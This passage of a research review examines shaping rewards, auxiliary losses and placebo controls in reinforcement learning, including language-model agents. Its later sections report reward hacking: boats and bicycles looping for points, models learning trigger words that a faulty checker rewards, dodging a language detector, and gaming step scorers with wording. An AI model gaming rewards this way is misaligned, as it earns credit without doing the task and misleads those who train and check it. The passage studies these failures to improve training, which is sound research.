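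Dabney and colleagues suggest that random signals bias the representation toward information largely unrelated to the task. They did not measure this bias directly, but they tested how well saved features could predict the values of later policies. Agents trained on random signals did worse on this test than agents trained on past policies. Random signals nevertheless gave the best results in some games where exploration is especially hard, which is consistent with Lyle and Rowland's findings. Dabney and colleagues also expect that a larger network would reduce the harm, because the random signals would then leave more features for the task.

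### Which policy to make predictions about

A prediction about the future depends on how the agent will act. Rafiee, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *What makes useful auxiliary tasks in reinforcement learning*, compared prediction tasks that assumed four different policies. One acted at random, one usually repeated its previous action, one was the policy for the main task, and a greedy one tried to maximize the predicted signal. The researchers trained a network on these predictions, froze its features, and trained a second network to perform the main task using those features.

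The experiments covered two simple control problems and two grid worlds, with 30 runs of the main task for each set of features. Nearly every policy, including the random one, improved on a baseline without this preparation. When the target was the change in the observation, the greedy policy helped most in almost every environment. This combination closely resembles pixel control. When the target was the observation itself, the choice of policy often made little difference, and in a grid world with a locked door the random policy was best. The main-task policy was often among the least useful, and in one case did worse than the baseline.

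These results do not isolate the effect of the predictions' content. The agent also followed the chosen policy during the preparation phase, so changing the policy changed both the prediction target and the situations the network was trained on. A policy that visits more varied situations could produce better features even if the prediction task added little. The baseline also had less total experience, since the other agents had already trained for 500 or 2,000 episodes.

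### Do the early gains hold up?

Later comparisons have been less favourable to auxiliary losses, particularly in control from camera images. One popular method, CURL, makes two randomly cropped copies of each image and trains the network to recognize that they come from the same image. This adds both an auxiliary loss and image augmentation (training on slightly altered images), so a fair ablation removes the loss but keeps the augmentation.

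Li, Shang and colleagues (2022), in *Does Self-supervised Learning Really Improve Reinforcement Learning from Pixels?*, made this comparison for a wide range of losses. Some matched different versions of an image, as CURL does, while others reconstructed images, detected rotations, or predicted actions and rewards. With equal data and augmentation, the losses brought no meaningful improvement over augmentation alone, even when an automated search looked for the best combination. Results on Atari followed a different trend, and no single method was best in every environment. The survey *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (2025) still credits reconstruction and CURL's loss with better learning from images, but the comparison by Li and colleagues suggests that much of CURL's improvement may come from augmentation.

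The effect of an auxiliary loss also depends on the length of training. CURL's original gains on Atari were measured after 100,000 interactions. Zheng and colleagues trained for far longer and found that CURL's loss eventually lowered scores. An auxiliary loss may thus speed up early learning without improving the final policy, as potential-based shaping can.

*Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) tested agents that adapt to new partners from recent experience. Auxiliary objectives, including predicting the next observation, made performance somewhat steadier in familiar settings, but the agents still failed on new layouts.

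*Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) shows that the effect of an auxiliary loss can depend on the content of its target, though it tested robots that plan with a learned model of the world, not policies trained on reward. In 2,000 block-stacking trials, a loss for the position of the robot's hand helped most when the block had to move less than 4 centimetres and hurt when it had to move more than 13. A loss for the block's position reversed this pattern, helping at distances between 4 and 13 centimetres but hurting when the block hardly had to move. Supervising both positions helped at short distances and did no harm at long ones.

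### When a random target is a fair placebo

Whether a random target works as a placebo depends on what determines the correct prediction.

| Random target | What determines the answer | What a gain would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Future values of random screen features | The current situation and what follows it | Many different questions about the environment are useful |
| The network's own initial outputs | The current screen | The network benefits from keeping its features varied |
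| New noise at every step | Nothing the agent can observe | An extra signal helps regardless of its content |

The first kind is a fair control for a claim about one particular question. If pixel control does no better than random features, for instance, then controlling pixels has no special benefit. But the agent still learns about its environment from this kind of control, so it doesn't fairly test the value of information in general.

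*Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) used the second kind as a treatment. The researchers added heads with random weights and trained the network to keep reproducing their initial outputs. These targets carry no information about the task or the future, but they force the network to keep distinguishing between screens. This helped preserve its ability to learn new targets and led to a large gain in Montezuma's Revenge. A designer who used such a target as a placebo might wrongly conclude that the real auxiliary loss did nothing, even if both losses had prevented the same collapse.

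Only the third kind removes all the information. Allchin tested it on a task in which the agent had to track a remainder after division by five. An extra symbol at each step revealed the hidden state with a set probability and was otherwise noise, and an auxiliary loss trained the agent to predict this symbol. When the symbol was always noise, the loss added nothing. When the symbol revealed the state 10% of the time, agents trained with the loss reached 93% of the best possible reward, but agents that saw the same symbols without having to predict them reached 90%, so most of that success came from the observations. The loss helped more on sequences longer than those in training, raising the score from 61% to 80%, although results varied considerably across the five seeds.

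Even pure noise is an imperfect control for a real target, because the network can stop learning from it. The best prediction of unpredictable noise is its average, which the auxiliary head can produce by setting its weights on the features to zero. The shared layers then receive almost no further updates from that loss, while a learnable target may continue to train them. A real target could therefore outperform noise both because it carries information and because it trains the shared layers more. When meaningless targets do help, as they did in Wang's language-model agents, the benefit cannot come from information about the task.

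## Shuffled, noise and dose-matched controls

A placebo reward is a fair comparison only if it trains the agent as much as the real signal does. Pure noise often trains the agent less, so researchers also use substitutes that share more of the real signal's properties. In recent experiments with language models, some real signals clearly outperformed these substitutes, while others did no better or much worse.

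### What each control holds fixed

Suppose an agent earns shaping rewards of 0, 0.3, 0, 0.1 and 0.6 over five steps. A shuffled control gives the same rewards in a random order, such as 0.6, 0, 0.1, 0 and 0.3, so they no longer go to the steps that earned them. A matched-noise control gives random rewards with the same variance. In a yoked control, the agent receives the rewards that another agent earned, whatever it does. Dose matching leaves the signals unchanged and gives each arm of the experiment the same amount of training.

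| Control | What it keeps the same | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffling | The real values and their spread | Rewarding the wrong steps can do harm, which flatters the real signal |
| Matched noise | The variance | The agent cannot raise the noise by changing its behaviour, as it can with a real signal |
| Yoking | The exact rewards, in order | The two agents soon act differently and learn from different data |
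| Equal dose | The amount of training | Arms can match on one measure of training and differ on another |

Shuffling sometimes changes very little. If training adds up the step scores of each answer, their order within the answer makes no difference, so the designer has to swap scores between answers instead. Shuffling also changes less when many scores are tied. Zhang shuffled two kinds of step score for household tasks in ALFWorld. Shuffling changed the score at 90.4% of steps for implicit credit, which varies continuously, but at only 26.0% for a judge that rated steps −1, 0 or 1. Shuffling the judge's scores therefore left much more of the original signal in place.

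Shuffling can also remove more than the designer intended. If a method tends to give more weight to the end of an answer, shuffling destroys that pattern along with any information about particular words. *Let Credit Follow Computation* (2026) therefore adds a second control, which divides answers into 20 equal parts and gives each part its average weight from the full method's training runs. If the real weights outperform the shuffled ones but not this fixed schedule, the position of a word explains the benefit.

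### Unequal training under equal budgets

Shuffled and real signals can also produce different amounts of training. Zhang trained a model under seven credit rules with identical budgets, but the number of optimizer steps per round ranged from 8 to 112 because one line of code dropped every turn with zero credit from the training batch. Rules that credited few turns therefore produced fewer updates. Under the rule that credited only turns marked as pivotal, the weights moved 1.37 units, compared with about 4.7 under the rules with dense credit.

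The differences in success rate between the trained models and their shuffled controls are too small to show much about the effect of the credit's content. The model trained on implicit credit succeeded in 37.0% of tasks and its shuffled control in 39.3% (95% interval for the difference: −15.9 to +11.2 points). The model trained on the judge's scores succeeded in 44.5% and its shuffled control in 40.9% (−26.4 to +33.7 points). Each arm had three seeds, and no arm reliably beat the untrained model's 42.2%.

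The unequal doses also led Zhang to withdraw an early interpretation of the trained models. Models trained on the same type of score gave similar probabilities to possible actions, and whether the scores carried real information made no detectable difference. Zhang first took this as evidence that the type of score affected the model and its information did not. But the type of score also influenced the dose, and once Zhang controlled for how far the weights had moved, the remaining association with score type was indistinguishable from zero. Zhang planned a dose-matched comparison but never ran it.

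Similar imbalances can arise in other systems. The software in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (2026) takes one optimizer step for every 512 sequences. When each role in a team of agents has its own trainable weights, a role with three parallel copies gets three times as many steps as a role with one copy.

Researchers can correct for some differences in the amount of training after it ends. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) compares checkpoints of two models that had trained on the same number of environment steps, to within 1%. Matching steps rather than updates matters because an agent that finishes its tasks sooner collects fewer steps per update. Matching steps does not equalize how far the weights move.

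Giving two arms the same limit on total update size doesn't ensure that they train by the same amount. *Coverage, Not Credit* (2026) shows this for a method that improves agents through random changes to their weights. One arm updated four modules and another updated one, with a maximum step of 0.5 per module. To equalize the maximum totals, the researchers cut the four-module arm's limit to 0.125 per module. They had predicted that its score would change by less than 0.02, but it fell by 0.072. Late in training, the steps had typically measured 0.10 to 0.15, so the 0.5 limit almost never applied, whereas the 0.125 limit probably did.

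Zhang recommends that researchers report, for every arm, the number of surviving examples, optimizer steps and updated tokens, how far the weights moved, and how much each control changed the original scores.

### A prediction reward that destroyed the policy

The most extensive set of controls comes from Wang, who trained 74 arms and registered predictions about their results in advance. Most of them used a single signal: how well a language-model agent predicted its next observation. In ALFWorld, the agent wrote down where it expected to be, whether it would see any objects, and what state a container would be in. A program compared this with the next observation and gave a score Φ between 0 and 1. The shaping reward at step t was

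0.1 × (Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁).

These rewards telescope, so they total at most 0.1 over an episode, or 1% of the reward of 10 for completing the task. They resemble potential-based shaping, but the invariance theorem does not apply because Φ depends on the agent's own predictions as well as the state.

With this reward and standard GRPO, the success rate of a 4-billion-parameter model rose to 34.4% by training step 25, declined from about step 45 and reached zero at step 85. By then its predictions were perfect, and every episode ran to the 50-step limit. The agent had drifted towards familiar situations in which it could always predict what it would see next. Wang compares this to the dark room problem, a puzzle about why a creature that tries to avoid surprise does not stay in a dark room.

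Models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters ended the same way. In all, eleven runs with this reward and the standard normalization collapsed, across different model sizes, group sizes and coefficients. Wang had predicted that the weakest model would collapse first and the strongest last. The smallest collapsed first, at step 30, but the largest reached zero at step 65, before the middle one. Wang's revised explanation is that a stronger model also learns to be predictable faster.

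### How normalization cancels the coefficient

Such a small reward could be so harmful because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose four answers all fail and earn bonuses of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. Their mean is 0.025 and their standard deviation is about 0.0112. Multiplying the bonuses by ten also multiplies the standard deviation by ten, so the advantages stay the same.

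| Bonuses | Advantages with the standard deviation | Advantages without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | −0.015, −0.005, 0.005, 0.015 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | −0.15, −0.05, 0.05, 0.15 |

More generally, let each failed answer earn C + λsᵢ, where C is the same for all of them and sᵢ is the answer's shaping score. The advantage is

Aᵢ = λ(sᵢ − s̄) / (λσₛ) = (sᵢ − s̄) / σₛ,

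where s̄ and σₛ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores. The coefficient λ cancels. Wang's agents also paid a penalty of 0.1 for invalid actions, and if differences in that penalty account for most of the group's spread, training mainly discourages invalid actions instead.

If one of four answers succeeds and earns 10, its advantage is 7.5, or 1.73 after dividing by the group's standard deviation. The best answer in the failed group, which earned a bonus of 0.04, has an advantage of 0.015, or 1.34 after dividing. The division therefore raises that answer's weight from one five-hundredth of a successful answer's to more than three quarters.

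Wang's software made the effect larger still by pooling the rewards from every step of the four episodes, up to 200 values, instead of comparing the four episode totals. By the same formula, the largest possible advantage is about 14 in a pool of 200 and 1.5 in a pool of four. Wang measured values between 5 and 9. Pooling also removed the protection that telescoping seemed to offer. If an agent's prediction scores alternate between 0 and 1, its shaping rewards alternate between +0.1 and −0.1. These nearly cancel over the episode, but each one stands out in the pool.

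Three runs with coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 agreed with the algebra. Their amplified advantages ranged from 7.2 to 9.1 with no trend, and each run ended with a success rate of 1% or less.

The collapse reinforces itself. As the agent fails more often, more groups contain no success, and the prediction reward determines more of the updates. Once every prediction is correct, Φ stops changing and the reward disappears, but by then the agent has no successes to learn from. Another 120 training steps did not restore a collapsed policy, and neither did removing the standard deviation after the collapse. Gradually withdrawing the reward worked only if Wang finished withdrawing it during the early period of improvement.

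### The rescue, and what noise of equal variance did

Removing the standard deviation from the start prevented the collapse. The table gives the success rates of the 4-billion-parameter model over 140 test games, with one training run per row.

| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Task reward only, standard GRPO | 42.9% |
| Prediction reward, standard GRPO | 0.7% |
| Prediction reward, groups without a success dropped | 40.7% |
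| Prediction reward, no division by the standard deviation | 52.9% |
| Task reward only, no division by the standard deviation | 57.9% |

The rescued run beat the standard baseline by 10 points, but the last row shows no benefit from the prediction reward. The same change to the normalization without the prediction reward scored 5 points higher, a difference within sampling error. Dropping the groups without a success also prevented the collapse, but it discarded between 23% and 77% of the samples at each step. The smaller dose may partly explain why this run did less well.

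Wang also replaced the prediction scores with random ones that had the same variance at each step. This run succeeded 23.4% of the time near the end of training, compared with 49.5% for the baseline and 1.0% for the real prediction reward. The extra variance was therefore harmful on its own, as expected when normalization turns it into large random updates. The content of the real signal made the result even worse, because the agent could increase that reward by changing its behaviour. However, each figure comes from a single run.

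Wang concludes that a dense reward is dangerous under this normalization if it keeps varying within groups while dominating the advantages, particularly when the agent can manipulate it. In one arm, agents earned a reward for reporting confidence and soon reported high confidence everywhere. This left few differences to amplify, and the policy did not collapse. The original prediction reward caused collapse with an algorithm that divides by a group's standard deviation, but not with PPO or two other algorithms that omit this division. Each of these tests used one seed. No version of the reward measurably improved on a baseline with the same normalization in ALFWorld or in the online shop WebShop.

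### Placebo targets for the auxiliary loss

Wang then used the same information in an auxiliary loss, training the network to produce the correct description of the next observation. The placebo targets removed progressively more of the content. One used correct descriptions from other situations, another put unrelated words into the same format, and a third used random words without the format. The table shows success rates over the same 140 games for every seed Wang had tested this way.

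| Training target | Seed 0 | Seed 42 | Seed 96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.9% | 40.7% | 48.6% |
| Real descriptions | 68.6% | 57.9% | 52.1% |
| Shuffled descriptions | 81.4% | 67.9% | – |
| Unrelated words in the same format | 87.1% | – | – |
| Random words without the format | 67.9% | – | – |
| No target, but a second pass over the data | 48.6% | – | – |

At seed 0, the three placebos averaged 78.8% and the real descriptions 68.6%. At seed 42, the one placebo reached 67.9% and the real descriptions 57.9%. An ablation that compared only the baseline and the real descriptions would have shown an average gain of 15.4 points, which a designer could easily have attributed to a better understanding of the household.

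A second pass over the data made little difference, so extra computation does not explain the gain. Adding random noise to the updates did not help either. Wang concludes that the auxiliary loss acts as a regularizer, a constraint that stabilizes training whatever the loss's target, but the experiments do not establish how.

The evidence that placebos beat real descriptions is weaker than the evidence that both helped. It comes from two seeds in the final tests, and from only one for the placebo with the highest score. Wang also had less precise measurements for three seeds from the end of training. The real descriptions scored 69.3%, 63.5% and 50.0%, and the shuffled ones 76.0%, 60.4% and 48.9%. The averages differ by less than a point, but a 95% interval for the difference, calculated from these three pairs, extends about 13 points in either direction, so the descriptions' content could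 still help or hurt moderately.

Other settings gave less consistent results. In a second set of ALFWorld games that tested generalization, the average gain from real descriptions fell from 15.4 to 7.9 points. In WebShop, real descriptions raised success by 3 points with one seed and lowered it by 14 with another. With the 8-billion-parameter model, two of three runs with real descriptions ended at zero success, while the third reached 85.0%. A single run with shuffled descriptions reached 79.3%. Halving the auxiliary loss weight rescued one of the collapsed seeds. Real descriptions may therefore have carried a risk that shuffled ones did not, but six runs of the larger model are too few to tell.

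### Real signals that beat their shuffled versions

*Hindsight Memory-PRM* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a clear content effect for an agent that manages the memory of a long conversation. At each turn, the agent writes a new entry, adds to an old one or does nothing. Another model later answers quiz questions from the stored entries. An entry earns 0.3 points if the answering model retrieves it for a question the model gets right, another 0.3 if the answer cites it, and another 0.4 if deleting it makes the answer wrong. An entry loses 1 point if deleting it makes a wrong answer right.

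| Training signal | Accuracy on new conversations |
|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 63.4% |
| Retrieval and citation credit, no deletion tests | 70.2% |
| Shuffled deletion results | 70.5% |
| Matched reward scale | 70.6% |
| Real deletion results | 77.5% |

The deletion tests added 7.3 points, and nearly all of that gain disappeared when Jia and colleagues shuffled the results. Matching the scale of the reward did not reproduce the gain either. The full method had a standard deviation of 0.8 points over three seeds, so a gap of 7 points is unlikely to be chance variation between runs. However, the questions came from only five conversations, which limits how far the result generalizes. The first gain, from 63.4% to 70.2%, has no shuffled control. Part of it could come from a larger dose, because nearly half of the groups had identical quiz scores and so produced no update from the outcome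 reward.

*GraphOPD* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the content of an auxiliary loss matters. The loss keeps a model close to what it was at the start of each batch, and weights some steps more than others. A step's weight depends on how far the model has drifted at that step and on a centrality score, which is high when the step draws on the results of many earlier ones. For instance, putting a heated apple on a table depends on having found, taken and heated it. The shuffled control keeps the same set of weights but assigns them to random steps.

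| Model size and test | Drift only | Shuffled centrality | Real centrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion, WebShop | 64.8% | 68.8% | 73.4% |
| 1.7 billion, SearchQA | 32.4% | 40.1% | 42.9% |
| 1.7 billion, ALFWorld | 59.4% | 59.4% | 63.3% |
| 7 billion, WebShop | 79.6% | 78.1% | 83.6% |
| 7 billion, SearchQA | 42.3% | 41.9% | 47.3% |
| 7 billion, ALFWorld | 87.5% | 85.9% | 91.9% |

With a third model of intermediate size included, the real scores beat the shuffled ones in all nine comparisons, by 2.8 to 6.2 points. Each shuffled result comes from one run, and Lin and colleagues tuned the balance between drift and centrality for the real version, so the individual gaps are uncertain, but their consistent direction is better evidence. The share of the benefit that came from content varied with the model. On SearchQA, a set of question-answering tests, the smallest model gained 10.5 points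 from centrality, and 7.7 of those points remained after shuffling. The largest model gained nothing from the shuffled scores.

Lin and colleagues had run a similar test on drift itself. When they applied the loss only to the steps with the most drift, the model did worse than when they applied it to the same number of randomly chosen steps. The gap was 1.5 to 3.2 points across all four numbers of steps they tried.

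*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a larger effect. Its method mixes credit for the whole episode with credit for individual steps, using a score to set the mixture at each step. Shuffling these scores within each episode lowered the success rate in ALFWorld from 96.88% to 88.54%. Episode credit alone gave 85.94%, so most of the method's advantage over episode credit alone depended on matching the scores to the right steps.

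### A yoked experiment with language models

Yoking preserves the order and timing of the rewards, which shuffling does not, but makes them independent of the agent's actions. The design comes from animal experiments of the 1960s, in which one dog could end an electric shock by pressing a panel, while a second dog received the same shocks with a panel that did nothing. Most of the second dogs later failed to escape shocks even when they could.

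*Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) applied the design to identical copies of a 0.6-billion-parameter model. Each copy played a text game in which it answered A or B twice. One copy earned a point with probability 0.9 for answering B and then A, and with probability 0.1 for any other sequence. Its yoked copy received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. Both also received a small penalty for starting with B.

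The original model could already produce the rewarded sequence. Across eight pairs, the copies whose rewards depended on their answers gave it in 4,039 of 4,096 games, while their paired controls gave it in 634. Schulz then trained all the copies on a new game. The copies with informative rewards improved more than their controls in every pair, by an average of 4.0 points. They learned faster, but both groups reached nearly the same performance after 16 updates.

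Schulz also trained copies without any reward in the first game, to test whether informative rewards had helped or uninformative ones had done harm. Yoked copies learned the new game about as fast as the copies without reward, while copies with informative rewards improved by 3.8 points more. The benefit of informative rewards therefore accounted for most of the difference.

The twins had also practised different answers. When Schulz trained copies to imitate the informed copies' answers without rewards, they kept 3.4 of the 3.8 points. A second experiment removed the difference in answers by giving both twins the same prewritten answers and the same number of rewards. For one twin, the rewards always followed B and then A, and for the other they came in random games. The first twin again learned a new task faster in all 16 pairs, by 8.7 points.

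This is strong evidence that the assignment of rewards matters even when their number and the answers are the same. The comparison does not equalize the dose in every sense, because rewards that always favour one sequence push the weights in a consistent direction, while randomly assigned rewards partly cancel. Schulz leaves open whether any consistent push would have the same effect. The experiment measured how fast a model learned a later game, not whether a shaping reward improved performance on the task it accompanied. It also used small models and very simple games.

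Yoking an agent's actions as well as its rewards creates another problem. Schulz cites work by Ostrovski and colleagues in which an active agent learned a task, but a passive agent trained on exactly the same data did not. A yoked agent can therefore do badly because it did not choose its own actions, even if the rewards it receives are informative.

### Why the results differ

The results probably differ partly because some signals are more closely tied to success than others. A deletion test directly measures whether a memory entry changes an answer, and centrality identifies steps that build on earlier progress. But an agent can predict its next observation perfectly without doing anything useful. Shuffling deletion results therefore destroys information that the agent needs, while shuffling descriptions of the next observation may not.

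The studies also differ in how the signal enters the update. Jia and colleagues subtract a group average from their rewards but do not divide by the standard deviation, so they avoid the amplification that ruined Wang's policies. Lin and colleagues use centrality to direct a loss towards certain steps, never as a reward. Nobody has tested the same set of signals under both kinds of normalization, and both as rewards and as ways to direct a loss, so it remains hard to separate the effects of a signal's content from those of its delivery across studies.

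Zhang's comparisons were inconclusive because training did not reliably improve the model under any credit rule, which left little gain for real content to explain, and because the results varied widely between seeds. The comparisons do not rule out a content effect as large as the one Jia and colleagues found.

Comparing a real signal with a shuffled one can overstate the benefit if shuffling hurts performance. A third arm without the signal shows whether this happened. In the memory experiment, the shuffled arm matched the arm without deletion tests, so the 7-point gap is a real gain. In ALFWorld, the 7-billion-parameter model did 6.0 points better with real centrality than with shuffled centrality, but only 4.4 points better than with drift alone. The remaining 1.6 points may reflect harm from emphasizing the wrong steps.

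## When shaping rewards distort what the agent learns

The best-known evidence that shaping rewards can distort what an agent learns comes from reports about single agents. In more recent experiments, researchers add a known error to the reward and check whether training amplifies it.

### The bicycle and the boat

In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described an agent that learned to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. A beginner almost never reaches a distant goal by chance, so they rewarded the agent for riding towards it. In their first experiments they did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, and collected the reward on the part of each lap that led towards the goal. This is the same kind of loop as in the corridor example. Ng and colleagues cited the case when they published their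 theorem a year later.

In 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI reported a similar failure in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Human players try to finish the race quickly, but the score rises when a boat hits targets along the course. An agent trained on the score learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and did not finish the race, yet the agent scored about 20% higher on average than human players. The targets worked like a shaping reward, but the agent received no separate reward for finishing.

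A single case of this kind proves that a reward permits a behaviour and that a learning algorithm can find it. The boat's high score also rules out a simple failure to learn. But neither case shows how often such failures happen, since researchers are more likely to publish a surprising failure than an uneventful run. Randløv and Alstrøm also noted that circles of a certain size are physically stable for a bicycle, so their agent may have circled partly to stay upright. Training a second agent without the reward for approaching the goal would have helped to separate the effect of stability from that of the reward.

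### Errors that strike at random

Recent controlled experiments use language models and a checker that marks each answer right or wrong, sometimes incorrectly. These errors affect the outcome reward, but accepting a wrong answer has the same effect as adding a bonus for it, so the results are also relevant to shaping rewards.

Two rates describe such a checker. The false-positive rate ρ+ is the probability that it rewards a wrong answer, and the false-negative rate ρ− is the probability that it rejects a correct one. On average, a correct answer then earns 1 − ρ− and a wrong answer earns ρ+. The difference between them is

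J = 1 − ρ+ − ρ−.

Suppose a checker accepts 20% of wrong answers (ρ+ = 0.2) and rejects 30% of correct ones (ρ− = 0.3). Correct answers then receive an average reward of 0.7 and wrong ones 0.2. The difference, J, is 0.5, half of what a perfect checker would give.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this does to GRPO when the errors are random, meaning that they depend only on whether the answer is correct. The average advantage of correct answers exceeds that of wrong ones by

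J / σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The sign of J therefore determines the direction of learning. If J is positive, correct answers become more common. If it is negative, wrong answers take over. At J = 0, the reward gives no direction on average, so the gains from coin-flip rewards must come from something this analysis leaves out.

Rad and colleagues estimate that a model trained with J = 0.5 needs about twice as many steps to reach the same point as one trained with error-free rewards. The formula implies a larger delay on some problems, because errors also change σ. With the example's error rates, the gap in advantage falls from 2.0 to 1.0 on a problem the model solves half the time. On a problem it solves one time in ten, the gap falls from 3.3 to about 1.2, so learning is nearly three times slower.

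When Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems and flipped some of the rewards, accuracy rose for positive J and fell for negative J, as predicted. At J = 0.3, the model scored lower when most errors accepted wrong programs (14.6) than when most rejected correct ones (16.0). With a perfect checker, it scored 20.8. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi (2026), reports these figures.

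The survey also includes results that J does not predict. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 after researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped only 30%. J was higher in that case (0.4 instead of 0.2), and the theory predicts only slower learning. Because training is finite, slower learning can also leave a model with a lower final score. Tolerance of random errors thus depends partly on the model and the training set-up.

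### Errors the model can trigger

A model cannot learn to cause random checker errors, but it can learn to cause errors that depend on what it writes, as Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) demonstrated in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* with arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They could calculate every answer exactly, so they knew when the checker was wrong. They trained two models with a perfect checker and with checkers that contained one planted error. The table gives the share of new problems each model answered correctly in a single attempt.

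| Checker used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

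Both models ended fairly close to the perfect-checker result with random errors, but far below the untrained models with the "python" error. Egashira and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the main experiments with three seeds and with a 32-billion-parameter model.

The two trigger words had different effects because they usually appear in different kinds of answers. A model that opens with "Certainly" goes on to solve the problem as usual, whereas one that mentions Python writes a short program it cannot run and makes up the output. Rewarding "python" therefore trained the models to stop calculating. Once nearly every answer contains the rewarded word, the rewards no longer differ and GRPO's updates stop. By then, the models rewarded for "Certainly" have reached a mediocre level, and those rewarded for "python" have lost the ability to do the calculations.

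Egashira and colleagues measured the quality of such habits by a phrase's conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that answers containing the phrase would have received from a perfect checker. They then trained OLMo3-7B 51 times, each time with a checker that accepted any answer containing a particular three-word phrase. Four of the runs illustrate the pattern.

| Rewarded phrase | Share of answers before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
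|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Phrases that accompanied correct answers spread, and learning levelled off early. Phrases that accompanied wrong answers ruined the model if they were common at the start. If they were rare, they tended to disappear before the model could exploit them, and training went almost as well as with a perfect checker. An error that ruins one model may also be harmless to another. For example, an instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the faulty checker never rewarded the word.

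The error rate before training is therefore a poor predictor of the damage. When few answers contain "python", ρ+ is low and J is close to 1, which seems safe. As more answers include the word, ρ+ rises towards 1 and J falls towards 0. In another comparison, the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the true value. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, but the models did worse, apparently because they learned to overestimate or underestimate.

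A checker that rejects correct answers can also distort behaviour, though with less effect on accuracy. When one checker rejected every correct answer written in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both models improved at arithmetic after a delay.

The reliability of the trigger also matters. When the checker rewarded wrong answers containing "python" only half the time, the models didn't exploit it and learned almost as well as with a perfect checker. At 80%, training was much slower, and the Qwen model began to collapse but recovered after about 100 steps. Gupta and Joshi attribute the result at 50% to a low conditional advantage, but that measure depends only on whether answers are truly correct, so the checker's reliability cannot change it. A likelier reason is that a correct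 answer always earned 1, while a wrong answer with the trigger earned 0.5 on average, so the model could still gain by calculating properly. This doesn't fully explain the result either, because at the start, when the models solved about a fifth of the problems, writing "python" would have earned more reward than an average attempt.

### Errors nobody planted

Planted triggers are easier to find than many real errors. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied a set of short programming problems whose original tests accept some programs that more thorough tests reject. Gupta and Joshi report that training with the weaker tests raised the recorded reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.20. The undeserved rewards did not become more common during training, possibly because a bug that slips past the tests for one problem does not help with the next, so the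 model has no general habit to learn.

The stable average hid real errors. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, nearly half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, and these were concentrated in tasks identifiable in advance. Fixing the 18 worst test sets removed about half of the undeserved reward.

Learned step scorers are easier to exploit because the same style of writing can earn a high score on every problem. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition problems with a step scorer as its only reward. The average score rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but the share of correct answers never exceeded about 4%.

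To find out what the scorer was rewarding, they rephrased the trained model's solutions without changing the mathematics. On new problems, the untrained model's solutions scored 0.246 and the trained model's scored 0.641, but the rephrased versions scored only 0.472. The share of the gain that disappeared was

(0.641 − 0.472) / (0.641 − 0.246) ≈ 43%.

That part of the gain came from wording. In a separate test, rephrasing ordinary solutions lowered the scores from a larger version of this scorer by only 0.02 on average, so rephrasing alone is unlikely to explain the drop. The other 57% of the gain remained after rephrasing, but that does not show that the reasoning improved, since almost none of the answers were correct. Tiwari and colleagues describe the resulting solutions as elaborate but flawed.

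A second scorer, which looks for the first wrong step, failed in another way. The model learned to write only one sentence, saying that it would solve the problem step by step. That sentence contains no mistake, so it earned a perfect score, and accuracy fell to zero. Tiwari and colleagues had earlier attacked this scorer by searching for strings of words that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. The scorer resisted that attack, but this did not guarantee that it was safe to train on.

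Both runs were harsher than ordinary shaping because they included no outcome reward and the model could solve so few of the problems that correct solutions rarely competed with other responses for reward. An outcome reward would push the model back towards the task in groups that contain a correct answer. In groups with no correct answer, the step scorer would still determine the update, and dividing by the standard deviation would amplify its influence, as in the collapse of Wang's household agents.

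### Repeated bonuses and one-time milestones

A shaping reward can create an incentive that its designer didn't intend. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, asked language models to write reward functions for small grid worlds, then trained agents with PPO. In one task, DoorKey, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One generated function gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and reached the goal only about 5% of the time.

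The bonus looks negligible beside a reward of up to 1 for reaching the goal. But the agents used a discount factor of 0.99, and an endless series of forward steps would be worth

0.02 / (1 − 0.99) = 2.

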